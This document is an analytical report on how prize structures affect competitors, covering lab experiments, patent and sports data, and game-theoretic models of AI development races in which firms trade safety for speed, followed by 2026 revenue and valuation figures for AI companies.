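The same pattern appeared in data from Atizo, a platform where companies ask the public for ideas, covering more than 260 contests and 6,000 contributors. Contributors tended to stop taking part over time, but less so if they had won a prize. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's, because prizewinners are probably keener and more able than other contributors and might have returned anyway.

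The experiment avoids that problem by assigning people to contests at random. But in the group with several prizes, more people stayed and they remained more motivated, and either effect could explain that group's better ideas in the second round.

### Do weaker competitors give up?

Freeman and Gelber (2010), in *Prize Structure and Information in Tournaments*, measured output rather than originality. In their experiment, 468 people in groups of six solved paper mazes for 15 minutes at 20 cents a maze. Half of the groups then learned how many mazes each member had solved. In a second 15-minute round, each group had $30 in prize money. In some groups, everyone received $5 regardless of score. In others, the top scorer received all $30, or the money was split into prizes of $15, $7, $5, $2 and $1.

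In groups that knew the earlier scores, people solved an average of 18.6 mazes with several prizes and 16.1 with one. In groups that didn't know the scores, the averages were 16.4 and 16.5.

The difference comes from the weaker half of each group. The table shows people's extra improvement between the rounds, compared with those who received equal pay.

| | Several prizes | One prize |
|---|---|---|
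| Knew the scores, stronger half | +2.5 | +2.7 |
| Knew the scores, weaker half | +4.2 | −0.1 |
| Didn't know the scores, stronger half | +5.7 | +5.4 |
| Didn't know the scores, weaker half | +2.0 | +2.0 |

When weaker contestants knew where they stood, a single prize of $30 motivated them no more than a guaranteed $5. Offering several prizes raised their effort without slowing the stronger half much. This helps to settle Minor's disagreement with Szymanski and Valletti about unequal contestants. Sharing the prize raised output when people knew who was likely to win, as in Szymanski and Valletti's model, and made almost no difference when they didn't.

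Groups offered several prizes did better overall, but this advantage is less certain than the effect on the weaker half. If the number of prizes made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4 per cent of the time when comparing scores, and about 10 per cent of the time when comparing improvement since the first round.

Money also explains only part of what people did. Participants who got the same pay however many mazes they solved, and who didn't know the scores, still solved 12.9 on average, more than three-quarters as many as those competing for prizes. Knowing the scores raised the average to 15.6, perhaps because people wanted to beat the others in the room.

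Because the mazes were on paper, participants could claim mazes they hadn't properly solved. Among stronger contestants who knew the scores, false claims were almost six times as common with a single prize as with equal pay, and three to four times as common with several prizes. Even the groups that cheated most averaged only about half a false claim per person, but the pattern suggests that a large prize gap encourages people near the front to cut corners as well as to work.

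Müller and Schotter (2010), in *Workaholics and dropouts in optimal organizations*, tested Moldovanu and Sela's theory and found another way averages can mislead. Total effort was close to the prediction, but individual effort did not rise smoothly with ability as the theory predicts. Low-ability people did little or nothing and high-ability people worked harder than predicted, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. Müller and Schotter suggest loss aversion as the cause, an explanation that Mermer's later model also uses.

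### What people do after an early win

Freeman and Gelber's participants couldn't see their rivals' progress during a round. Lauber, March and Sahm (2022), in *Optimal and Fair Prizing in Sequential Round-Robin Tournaments*, studied contests in which people know who is ahead. In a tournament of three players, A plays B, then A plays C, and then B plays C. The player who spends more points wins the match, and both lose what they spent. Two wins usually earn first prize and one win earns second.

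The second prize was worth nothing, half as much as the first or the same as the first, but the prizes always added up to 600 points. The 174 participants, at the University of Bamberg in Germany, played 20 tournaments each. The results below come from the last 13, when behaviour had settled, and leave out six people who spent all their points almost every time.

| First and second prize | Predicted total effort | Actual total effort |
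|---|---|---|
| 600 and 0 | 302 | 661 |
| 400 and 200 | 600 | 391 |
| 300 and 300 | 342 | 332 |

The theory predicted that players would spend the most when the second prize was half the first. Instead, they spent the most when there was no second prize, and lost money on average. The small difference between the two contests with a second prize could be due to chance.

The size of the second prize also changed how players responded to an early win or loss. The table shows player A's average effort in the first and second matches.

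| First and second prize | A won the first match | A lost the first match |
|---|---|---|
| 600 and 0 | 122, then 215 | 29, then 44 |
| 400 and 200 | 83, then 69 | 33, then 36 |
| 300 and 300 | 76, then 31 | 30, then 50 |

Early winners worked harder to win the contest when there was a single prize, but eased off when there were two equal prizes. With two equal prizes, a player with one win has at least a two-thirds chance of a prize even after losing the next match, and so has little reason to try harder.

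Part of the fall in effort would happen anyway, because people who win a match have often just made an unusually large effort. But that can't explain why effort rose so much under the single prize. When the second prize was half the first, effort fell only slightly, and the fall disappeared when Lauber and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants. So in this experiment, leaders clearly eased off only when second place paid as much as first.

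Laggards also spent more than the theory predicted. Suppose there is no second prize and B has beaten A. If C then beats A, C must face B in an even match for the whole prize, and neither should expect to gain from that match. The theory therefore predicts that C will make no effort against A. In the experiment, players in C's position spent an average of 86 points against A, and those who reached the deciding match spent another 241. Players in C's role lost about 83 points per tournament on average.

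Lauber, March and Sahm (2026), in *Three-player round-robin tournaments in the lab*, call this a "dissipation trap". They think C expects the first defeat to demoralise A and tries to take advantage, but ends up in an expensive final. People may also simply enjoy winning.

Other experiments have found more discouragement. *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests* (Klein and Schmutzler, 2021) compared a small prize in each period with one large prize that also depended on past performance. The large prize increased effort, but by less than the theory predicted, and it intimidated people who had fallen behind. With repeated small prizes, people who had lost worked harder than winners who had made the same effort in the first period, which Klein and Schmutzler call a revenge effect.

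### Ranking points in the Davis Cup

Professional sport offers a test with experienced competitors and more at stake. In the Davis Cup, a tennis competition between national teams, each tie is a series of up to five matches. Iqbal and Krumer (2019), in *Discouragement effect and intermediate prizes in multi-stage contests*, examined 2,447 of these matches and found the usual discouragement effect, in which players did worse when their team was behind.

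Some matches also carried points towards a player's own world ranking, which gave players a reason to try even if their team was losing. In these matches the discouragement effect disappeared. When the stronger player's team was behind, that player was almost 20 percentage points more likely to win than in similar situations without ranking points.

The result could instead reflect other differences between matches with and without points. The Independent's *Davis Cup's prestige hit with loss of ranking incentive* reports that only matches in the elite World Group and its play-offs carried points, so they involved better teams. Iqbal and Krumer checked for this and concluded that better players did not explain the result.

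The points resemble the battle prizes in Konrad and Kovenock's model more than a second-place payoff, because a player could earn them in a single match and the losing team got nothing extra for coming second. The largest gain was for strong players on losing teams, so the result doesn't show that a reward can make a weak player competitive.

### What happens to firms that lose a patent race

Jeffrey Kuhn and Neil Thompson's patent-race study, reported by IPWatchdog, can show how losing affects a firm, though nobody varied the prizes. The study relies on the patent office keeping new applications secret for a time, which means two firms may apply to patent the same invention without knowing about each other. When they apply close together, luck partly determines which firm applies first, so later differences between winners and losers probably result from the race itself.

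Kuhn and Thompson found that losers' abandonment rate was three times that of winners, and that winners did 14 per cent more follow-up innovation. Coming second therefore seems to reduce later investment. But the article doesn't give the actual abandonment rate for either group, and three times a low rate could still be low, so the finding doesn't show that most losers quit.

Races are also more common where patents are weaker. About 16 per cent of computing patents and 13 per cent of communications patents come from races, compared with 5 per cent in biotechnology. A weak patent is easier to work around, which leaves more for the loser. If a larger payoff for the loser mainly led firms to wait for one another, races ought to be rarer in computing than in biotechnology.

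But there are other explanations. Medical trials are so expensive that biotechnology firms may avoid races by buying their competitors or leaving the field. Firms in areas with many races also file 53 per cent more patents and seem to patent in smaller steps, so some of these races may be for minor improvements.

### How much applies to large firms?

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about entry. Graff Zivin and Lyons's participants signed up before they knew how the money would be divided, and Freeman and Gelber's were already in the room. *The Creativity Contest* predicts that several prizes attract more entrants when judges' tastes are hard to guess, because an idea then only has to reach the top group. The closest evidence is Hofstetter and colleagues' return rates, which favour sharing. A firm that pays for staff and equipment every month may care more about whether to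 stay than about how hard to work, so the experiments could understate how much a good second-place payoff encourages it to stay.

The stakes are also much lower in experiments than in real races. Participants in Lauber and colleagues' 2022 experiment took home about €14 on average, so refusing to give up cost them little. Firms that could lose billions might quit sooner. But executives may enjoy winning too, and they are mostly spending other people's money, so they might also refuse to give up.

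The number of rivals matters especially for the finding about novelty, because a contest with ten prizes and 66 entrants is unlike a market with two or three large firms. In Fang, Ke and colleagues' model, sharing the prize between two contestants has no effect on risk-taking as long as first place still pays more, because each contestant wants the best chance of beating the other. With three or more contestants, a top-heavy split encourages risk, because beating one rival may not be enough to come first.

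Large firms usually compete over several generations of a product, so they resemble Hofstetter and colleagues' returning contestants more than people at a weekend contest. A firm probably won't leave because it feels less competent, but income from second place can fund its next attempt. Losing a competitor also matters more in a small market than on a platform with thousands of contributors.

The best prize structure also depends on whether a race rewards originality or steady work. Firms that already know what to build and are competing to build it faster are more like the people solving mazes, for whom several prizes worked at least as well as one. Freeman and Gelber found that several prizes were best even when they counted only the top score in each group, though by a smaller margin. If firms need a new idea, the software contest is a better guide, and its results support a large first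 prize.

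## What do models of AI races assume the loser gets?

Firms racing to build a powerful AI system can gain time by doing less safety work, but a disaster caused by one firm's system could hurt all of them. Formal models of AI races include this tradeoff, so a firm in these models can lose either to a rival whose system works safely or to one whose system causes a disaster. The better it is to lose to a safe rival, the less risk a firm should be willing to take to win.

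### Enmity between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its system works without a disaster. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a safe system, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. As in other contests, we can call the winner's prize W and the loser's prize L. Here W is 1 and L is 1 − e, so enmity equals the gap between the two prizes.

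Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can afford to be careful up to the point where the two are equal:

s − Δ = (1 − e)s

s = Δ/e

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's system has a 20 per cent chance of being safe. If the loser's payoff, L, rises to 0.5, enmity falls to 0.5 and the chance of safety rises to 40 per cent. Once L reaches 0.8, the leader takes every precaution, because the laggard would rather lose to a safe system than win with a dangerous one.

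Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't even know that. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams, when maximum capability is 1:

| What teams know | L = 0 (enmity 1) | L = 0.5 (enmity 0.5) | L = 0.75 (enmity 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 47% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 23% |

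A better payoff for the loser reduces the risk in every row, but by much less when teams know only their own capability. In that case the risk is at least 33 per cent whenever there is any enmity. If only one team took more care, it would lose to a less careful rival, so its caution would not make the winning system safer.

Enmity can reflect pride, fear and politics as well as money. A company might earn billions as runner-up and still fear what the winner would do with its system. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging.

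Enmity also depends on how bad a disaster would be. On any scale of payoffs, it equals the gap between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and disaster. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, assumes that losing to the other side's AI is as bad as winning is good. If winning is worth 1 and losing −1, enmity is 1 when a disaster is also worth −1, but only 0.2 when a disaster is worth −9. Rivals who dread losing to each other can therefore still have low enmity if they dread a disaster much more.

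### Making the winner share

A Windfall Clause is a promise by AI developers to give away a large share of any extremely high profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model. The money goes to good causes, so the losing firms benefit only to the extent that they value those causes.

Suppose enmity is 1 and firms value a donated pound at 60 per cent of a pound they keep. If the winner has to donate half of a prize worth 1, winning is worth 0.8, with 0.5 from the half it keeps and 0.3 from the half it donates. Losing is worth 0.3, because the loser values the same donation. The gap between winning and losing falls from 1 to 0.5.

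Safety in this model depends on the size of the gap compared with the winner's payoff:

s = Δ · W/(W − L)

For a leader ahead by 0.2, safety rises from 20 per cent to 32 per cent. Full safety requires a pledge of about 87 per cent. The leader still gains from this pledge, because it replaces a 20 per cent chance of a prize worth 1 with a certain payoff worth 0.65. The laggard's average payoff rises from 0 to 0.52. Bova and colleagues find that joining is beneficial in a wide range of cases, and that the benefits are largest when the race is most dangerous.

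The pledge does nothing for safety if firms place no value on the causes. In that case it reduces W and leaves L at 0, so the gap is still the winner's whole payoff, and the pledge lowers the value of avoiding a disaster along with the value of winning. A leader far in front may also refuse to sign. If it is ahead by 0.8 and values donated money at a tenth of its own, a pledge large enough for full safety would cut its average payoff from 0.80 to 0.36.

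Bova and colleagues propose that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no firm gives up money while a rival keeps its own. Enforcement is harder, because a firm that wins such a race may be powerful enough to disrupt any legal case against it.

### A prize for partial success

Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model pay nothing to take part, whereas *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) has them paying for research. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people can. Each team in this model wants the best possible chance of building the first AGI, provided that it breaks even on average.

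A team that invests x while its rival invests y succeeds with probability:

a · x/(b + x + y)

Here a is the highest chance of success that the team's technology allows, and b measures how hard the research is. If the prize is 1 and each unit of research costs c, the team breaks even when total investment is a/c − b. The team with the highest break-even level invests up to that level, and its rivals stay out because they would lose money.

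If a is 0.5, b is 0.2 and c is 1 for the strong team, it invests 0.3 and has a 30 per cent chance of success. A weaker rival, with b at 0.3, has a limit of only 0.2 and invests nothing.

If the same research could also produce a lesser system worth 0.4, with a chance of up to 50 per cent, the strong team could afford to invest 0.5, and its chance of building the decisive system would rise to 36 per cent. The lesser prize can also lead a team to start research that nobody would otherwise attempt. If a is only 0.15, no team invests for the main prize alone. With the lesser prize, the strong team invests 0.15 and has a 6 per cent chance of building the decisive system.

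The lesser prize in Naudé and Dimitri's model works through the participation force, because it covers part of the cost of research. A team has to do research to get it, so it is an earned payoff. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a losing team receives 1 − e even if it has done nothing, and a higher loser's payoff, L, improves safety by narrowing the prize gap. The gap has no effect on Naudé and Dimitri's teams, because they want the highest chance of the main prize that they can afford.

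The two results can therefore both be right. A better reward for falling short may bring more money into AI research while making each competitor less willing to take risks to win. Naudé and Dimitri's model can't show which effect is larger, because its teams don't choose between speed and safety. Naudé and Dimitri expect the extra investment to improve the quality of research, but their model doesn't require teams to spend it on precautions.

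The finding that only the strongest teams take part depends on what teams want. If the strong team in the example maximises profit instead, it invests 0.08, and the weaker rival enters and invests 0.12. Two teams are now in the race, but the chance that either builds the decisive system falls from 30 to 22 per cent.

Naudé and Dimitri also recommend taxing AI, which in their model reduces investment. In Bova and colleagues' model, a flat tax would not affect safety if firms did not value what the government did with the money. A tax that is higher for dangerous systems, as Naudé and Dimitri propose, could do more for safety.

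### How decisive is a small lead?

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) introduces its model with a story from the American atomic bomb project. In 1942, physicists on the project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. Most competitors in the model are less cautious than Compton.

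Each competitor chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but a catastrophe follows if anyone passes an unknown threshold. The winner gets π, the losers get 0, and everyone gets −1 in a catastrophe. Compton's stated view corresponds to a π of 0.

The contest works like the lottery contest, with an added exponent. If two competitors choose x and y, the first wins with probability:

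x^α/(x^α + y^α)

A larger α makes a small lead more decisive. Suppose winning is worth 0.5, α is 4 and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In the safest equilibrium, both competitors choose 0.29, which gives a 29 per cent chance of catastrophe. If α is 8, the chance rises to 44 per cent.

Polborn's losers get nothing, but the same calculation works if they get something. The table shows the risk when the loser receives a quarter of the same total prize:

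| | Winner gets 0.5, loser gets 0 | Winner gets 0.375, loser gets 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 4 | 29% | 17% |
| α = 8 | 44% | 29% |

In this example, giving the loser a quarter of the prize offsets a doubling of α. The size of the prize gap and the decisiveness of a small lead both matter, and each can change without the other. A market might be very sensitive to small differences in quality and still leave the second firm with a good income.

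*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) also studies decisiveness, along with what competitors know about one another's capabilities. In its model, as in Polborn's, a disaster affects everyone.

The models differ on whether adding competitors raises the risk. In Polborn's model, when α is 4, the risk falls from 29 per cent with two competitors to 23 per cent with five, because a small increase in strength is less likely to decide the winner. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when enmity is 1 and teams know one another's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 67 per cent with two teams to 83 per cent with five.

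### Racing at an expected loss

Both competitors in Polborn's first example would be better off if neither raced. With no prize for the loser and α at 4, each has an average payoff of −0.11, which is worse than surviving and losing for certain. But a competitor that backed down alone would have an average payoff of −0.29, because it would still face the 29 per cent risk from its rival's technology and would have no chance of winning.

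Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find similar behaviour among firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they were in the market, so they might as well take part and hope to win.

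A low payoff for the loser doesn't necessarily drive firms out of the race. A firm that quits saves its research costs, but it gives up its chance of winning and still bears much of the risk of a catastrophe.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe changes direction at the critical market size. Below that size, according to the Harris School of Public Policy, extra resources can make development safer because firms spend some of them on safety. A second-place income could have a similar effect if firms spent it on research, although that is different from a promise of money after the race.

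### When the follower gets almost nothing

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, looks at the moment when two rivals decide whether to deploy AGI. The leader pays an investment cost, I, and gets most of the value, V. The follower pays nothing and gets a share, S, which Tan expects to be close to zero for AGI. The system is safe with probability π, and otherwise both suffer a loss of D:

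leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect which position is better. Each firm wants to deploy first once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose I is 10, the chance of safety is 80 per cent and a catastrophe would cost each firm 100. When V is 20 and the follower gets nothing, the leader can expect to lose 14 and the follower 20. Both would prefer to lead, even at a loss. The table shows how the follower's share changes this:

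| Follower's share, S | Value at which leading beats following | Value at which leading breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 46.9 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 62.5 |

Tan calls the range between the two values the "suicide region", because firms there deploy at an expected loss. In this example, the region disappears when the follower's share is 40 per cent. If the loss from a catastrophe were ten times as large and the follower got nothing, firms would still deploy at a value of 12.5, but would need 262.5 to break even. The follower's share would then have to be about 49 per cent to close the region.

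The result depends heavily on what happens if a firm waits. Tan assumes the rival will then deploy at once, with the same risk of catastrophe. If waiting gave both firms more time for safety work, the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan contrasts the model with an earlier one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which rivals choose whether to cooperate before the race starts. In that model, a large enough risk can make restraint stable.

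For sharing to slow the race, the follower must also receive its share without spending to earn it. Suppose the follower also had to spend 10 before it could serve its 40 per cent of the market. At a value of 62.5, the leader would break even and the follower would lose 10, so firms would again hurry to lead. When leading and following cost the same, leading is better whenever the follower's share is below half. A payment from a treaty or a Windfall Clause might therefore slow deployment, while an equally large market share won by building a rival system would not.

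Sharing may also fail when a firm thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose it believes its system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 per cent chance. Deploying first would cut its expected catastrophe costs by 10, enough to cover its whole investment. It would therefore want to lead whatever the market was worth, even if the market were split equally. A larger catastrophe would strengthen its incentive to lead.

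*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) instead models a two-company race in which unsafe development is faster but adds to the risk of a setback that affects only the winner, or both companies if they tie. The setback wipes out the winner's prize and earlier earnings, while a company that loses outright keeps what it has earned. If only the leader bore the catastrophe in Tan's example, firms would wait until the value reached 37.5 before deploying, even if the follower got no share.

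### Learning from a rival's launch

A firm that follows can also benefit from seeing whether its rival's system is safe. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make firms deploy earlier or later than would maximise their joint profit. A first-mover advantage can make them deploy too early. If they can learn from a rival's experiment for free, they may delay and leave the market with too few entrants.

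This is the same choice between hurrying and waiting as in other innovation races, except that a follower that waits avoids a dangerous test as well as research costs. Choi and colleagues find that premature deployment is more likely when firms' technologies are closely related. This may be because a follower with a similar system can't expect to take over the market if the leader's system fails, since its own would probably fail too.

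A waiting game may be no safer than a race, because one firm still has to launch first. If a launch could cause a catastrophe for everyone, the firms that waited would learn about the danger too late to avoid it.

### What changes if a laggard can leave?

Armstrong and colleagues, Bova and colleagues, and Polborn all assume a fixed number of competitors and no cost of taking part, so no one drops out. Tan's firms can decline to deploy first, but there are always two of them, and the follower has no further costs to avoid by dropping out. We can use these models to study how a higher L changes the prize gap, but not whether it keeps a laggard in the race.

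Suppose we change Armstrong and colleagues' model so that the laggard can leave the race. The leader is 0.2 ahead, and everyone knows it. The laggard first decides whether to stay. Staying reduces its payoff by 0.05, but it can collect L only if it stays. If it leaves, the leader has no rival and chooses full safety.

| L, paid only if the laggard stays | Does the laggard stay? | Leader's safety | Leader's safety if the laggard can't leave |
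|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 100% | 20% |
| 0.1 | No | 100% | 22% |
| 0.3 | Yes | 29% | 29% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 40% | 40% |
| 0.8 | Yes | 100% | 100% |

If the laggard can't leave the race, raising the second-place payoff, L, never makes the leader less safe. If the laggard can leave, safety drops from 100 to 25 per cent when L passes 0.2, because the payoff is then just large enough to keep the laggard in the race. Safety recovers as L rises further, so a modest second-place payoff is more dangerous in this case than none or a very large one.

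If the laggard instead receives L whether or not it stays, it always leaves, because staying costs money and makes the leader less careful. With L at 0.5, staying is worth 0.15 to the laggard after costs, while leaving is worth 0.5.

The example assumes that the leader can see the laggard drop out and that the laggard can't come back. It also leaves out the danger from other rivals. Other models treat stopping in more detail. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), for example, a firm that stops keeps earning from the technology it has already built.

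| Model | What the loser gets | Is dropout possible? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | 1 − e if the winner's system is safe, 0 in a disaster | No | Lower enmity makes the winner safer |
| Bova and colleagues | As above, but the winner gives part of the prize to causes the loser may value | No | Pledges improve safety if firms value the causes |
| Naudé and Dimitri | Nothing, or a lesser prize for partial success | Yes, by investing nothing | Only the strongest invest, and a lesser prize makes them invest more |
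| Polborn | 0, or −1 in a catastrophe | No | Risk rises when a small lead is more decisive |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A share in any catastrophe, even outside the market | Leaving gives no protection from a catastrophe | Firms in large markets race at a negative expected value |
| Tan | A market share near zero, and the same catastrophe as the leader | No, but a firm can let its rival deploy first | Firms deploy too early unless the follower's share is large |
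| *Humans Are More Diverse* | Earlier earnings but no prize, and no risk of a setback | No | Unsafe development is a gamble for the winner |
| Choi and colleagues | A chance to learn from the rival's launch | Firms can delay entry | Firms may deploy too early or wait too long |

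## How much is second place worth in the AI market?

In models of AI races, the loser's payoff is an assumption, ranging from nothing to almost as much as the winner's. Company accounts from late 2026 give some idea of the real payoff, but the answer depends on whether we measure revenue, current profit or expected future profit. Firms race mainly for expected future profit.

### Revenue and losses

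Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, took in about $10 billion, or 59 per cent as much. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) takes Anthropic's figure from the filing for its stock market listing and OpenAI's from press reports of what it told investors.

Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 and treats the cloud company's cut as a cost. OpenAI records only its own share of some sales made through cloud companies. In Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), a source said that recording only its own share would lower Anthropic's revenue by about 6 to 10 per cent. Anthropic would still be more than $5 billion ahead for the quarter.

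OpenAI led at the start of the year. The table shows quarterly revenue in billions of dollars, some of it calculated from reported growth rates.

| 2026 | Leader | Runner-up | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | OpenAI, 5.7 | Anthropic, 4.8 | 0.9 |
| Second quarter | Anthropic, 11.5 | OpenAI, 6.7 | 4.8 |
| Third quarter | Anthropic, 17.0 | OpenAI, 10.0 | 7.0 |

Second-place revenue doubled from the first quarter to the third, but the gap between first and second place also grew. If the two were sharing a fixed prize, a larger payoff for second place would have narrowed the gap. A market growing this fast can give a laggard more reason both to stay in the race and to try to win.

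Profits differ much more than revenue. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which excludes $2.6 billion in employee stock pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million. Without stock pay and donations, it made $2.5 billion, according to Deutscher's *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (2026). Its result also includes a $5 billion charge for computing capacity it had to buy at short notice.

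In the third quarter, OpenAI's adjusted loss was 109 per cent of its revenue, down from 150 per cent three months earlier. The loss still grew in dollars.

Google and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, are harder to place because their results mix AI models with other businesses. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives Google Cloud's revenue as $30.7 billion and its operating profit as $11.1 billion. Much of that comes from renting out computers. SpaceX's AI revenue was $7.6 billion, and Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026) attributes its growth to computer leases and the purchase of the coding tool Cursor, as well as to xAI's Grok models.

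Anthropic rents computers from both companies, and Deutscher puts the SpaceX deal alone at more than $100 billion. A company with a weaker model can therefore make money from the leader's success. That income is an unearned payoff in the race to build the best model, because the company would keep it even if it stopped developing models.

Smaller developers earn far less than the top two, Anthropic and OpenAI. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, found that every other company devoted to developing models had revenue below $1 billion a year at last count. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as those two combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

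The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI took 89 per cent of the revenue of 34 top AI start-ups. That comparison leaves out established companies such as Google. You and Bye cite an estimate of nearly $200 billion a year for the whole generative AI market, which would give the two companies slightly more than half.

### What investors expect

OpenAI's investors accept losses of this size because they hope for profits later. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, writes that Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion, while OpenAI's latest target for a private valuation was $1.25 trillion. That target is 83 per cent of Anthropic's value, despite OpenAI's much lower revenue and far larger losses. Pejic doubts that OpenAI could get close to it on the stock market.

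We can't infer the second-place payoff, L, from either valuation. Each is closer to V in the innovation race, the value of being in the race, which includes the chance of winning. Suppose investors value a company at $1.2 trillion. If they think it has a 40 per cent chance of being worth $3 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing, L is zero. If they instead expect the company and its rival each to end up worth $1.2 trillion, L is $1.2 trillion and the prize gap is zero.

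Company forecasts are also inconclusive. SaaStr's *Anthropic just passed OpenAI in revenue while spending 4x less* gives projections that OpenAI will lose $85 billion in 2028 and break even only after 2030. They also show Anthropic becoming profitable in 2028 or 2029, but it already made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026.

### Why several companies might do well

*Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 OECD policy brief, uses the term "AI Economic Frontier" for the best models available at each price. The number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and a place on it typically lasts only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026.

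A cheap, modest model can be on this frontier if nothing better sells for the same price, so the eight developers aren't all competing to build the most capable model. Customers also don't necessarily spend less when prices fall, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens (the pieces of text that developers charge for) than a simple question does.

The lead changes so often partly because customers can switch easily. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo point out that a Facebook user who leaves loses contact with friends, whereas a company can change its AI supplier by altering a setting. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's contracts often let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in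 contracted future revenue, less than it took in during the second quarter.

Large customers also split their business among developers. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* reports that corporate technology teams avoid long commitments to one model, and that several Wall Street banks want to offer their staff a choice of models. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that a single dominant developer would be a bigger worry than continued competition.

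Easy switching helps a company reach second place but also makes that position easy to lose. If customers can leave immediately, a small lead in quality can shift a lot of revenue, which in Polborn's model makes competitors take more risks. Buying from several suppliers reduces this effect, since a customer who already uses two models may shift only part of its work. Anthropic is also trying to make switching harder by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

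A company can also survive by being the best for some customers. In *Market Games for Generative Models*, Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026) give an example in which two companies each choose one of two models to offer. Half the users are in group A and half in group B, and each user goes to whichever company serves them better.

| | Score with group A | Score with group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
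| Model 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Model 2 is much better on average, but the companies choose different models. A company's payoff is its share of the users multiplied by the score they give it. The company that offers Model 1 wins all of group A and gets a payoff of 0.45. If both offered Model 2, they would split the users and get 0.41 each.

In the same example, the companies choose different models only if group A makes up between about 46 and 58 per cent of users. Outside that narrow range, both offer the model that suits the larger group. However, Wei and colleagues leave out prices. Two companies selling the same model would probably undercut each other, which would give them more reason to offer different models.

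OpenAI and Anthropic have specialised to some extent. Pejic writes that ChatGPT still dominates among consumers, while Anthropic has 55 per cent of what businesses spend on direct access to language models. The 55 per cent figure comes from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic and so has an interest in the result. It also leaves out much of Google's business, because Google bundles AI with its office software and cloud services. The two companies' markets increasingly overlap. OpenAI's president said that its sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter and now bring in over half of its revenue.

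### Why one company might pull ahead

Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) describes an AI market that was already very competitive. When they first wrote about it in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, sixteen developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and users would have preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's in only about 55 per cent of comparisons. Korinek and Vipra still expected pressure towards concentration, mainly because of scale.

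Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so a company with more customers can spread the cost over more of them. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models, four times the $2.4 billion it spent on computing to serve customers. That research spending was 60 per cent of its revenue. A rival with half the revenue would have to spend 119 per cent of its own revenue to match it.

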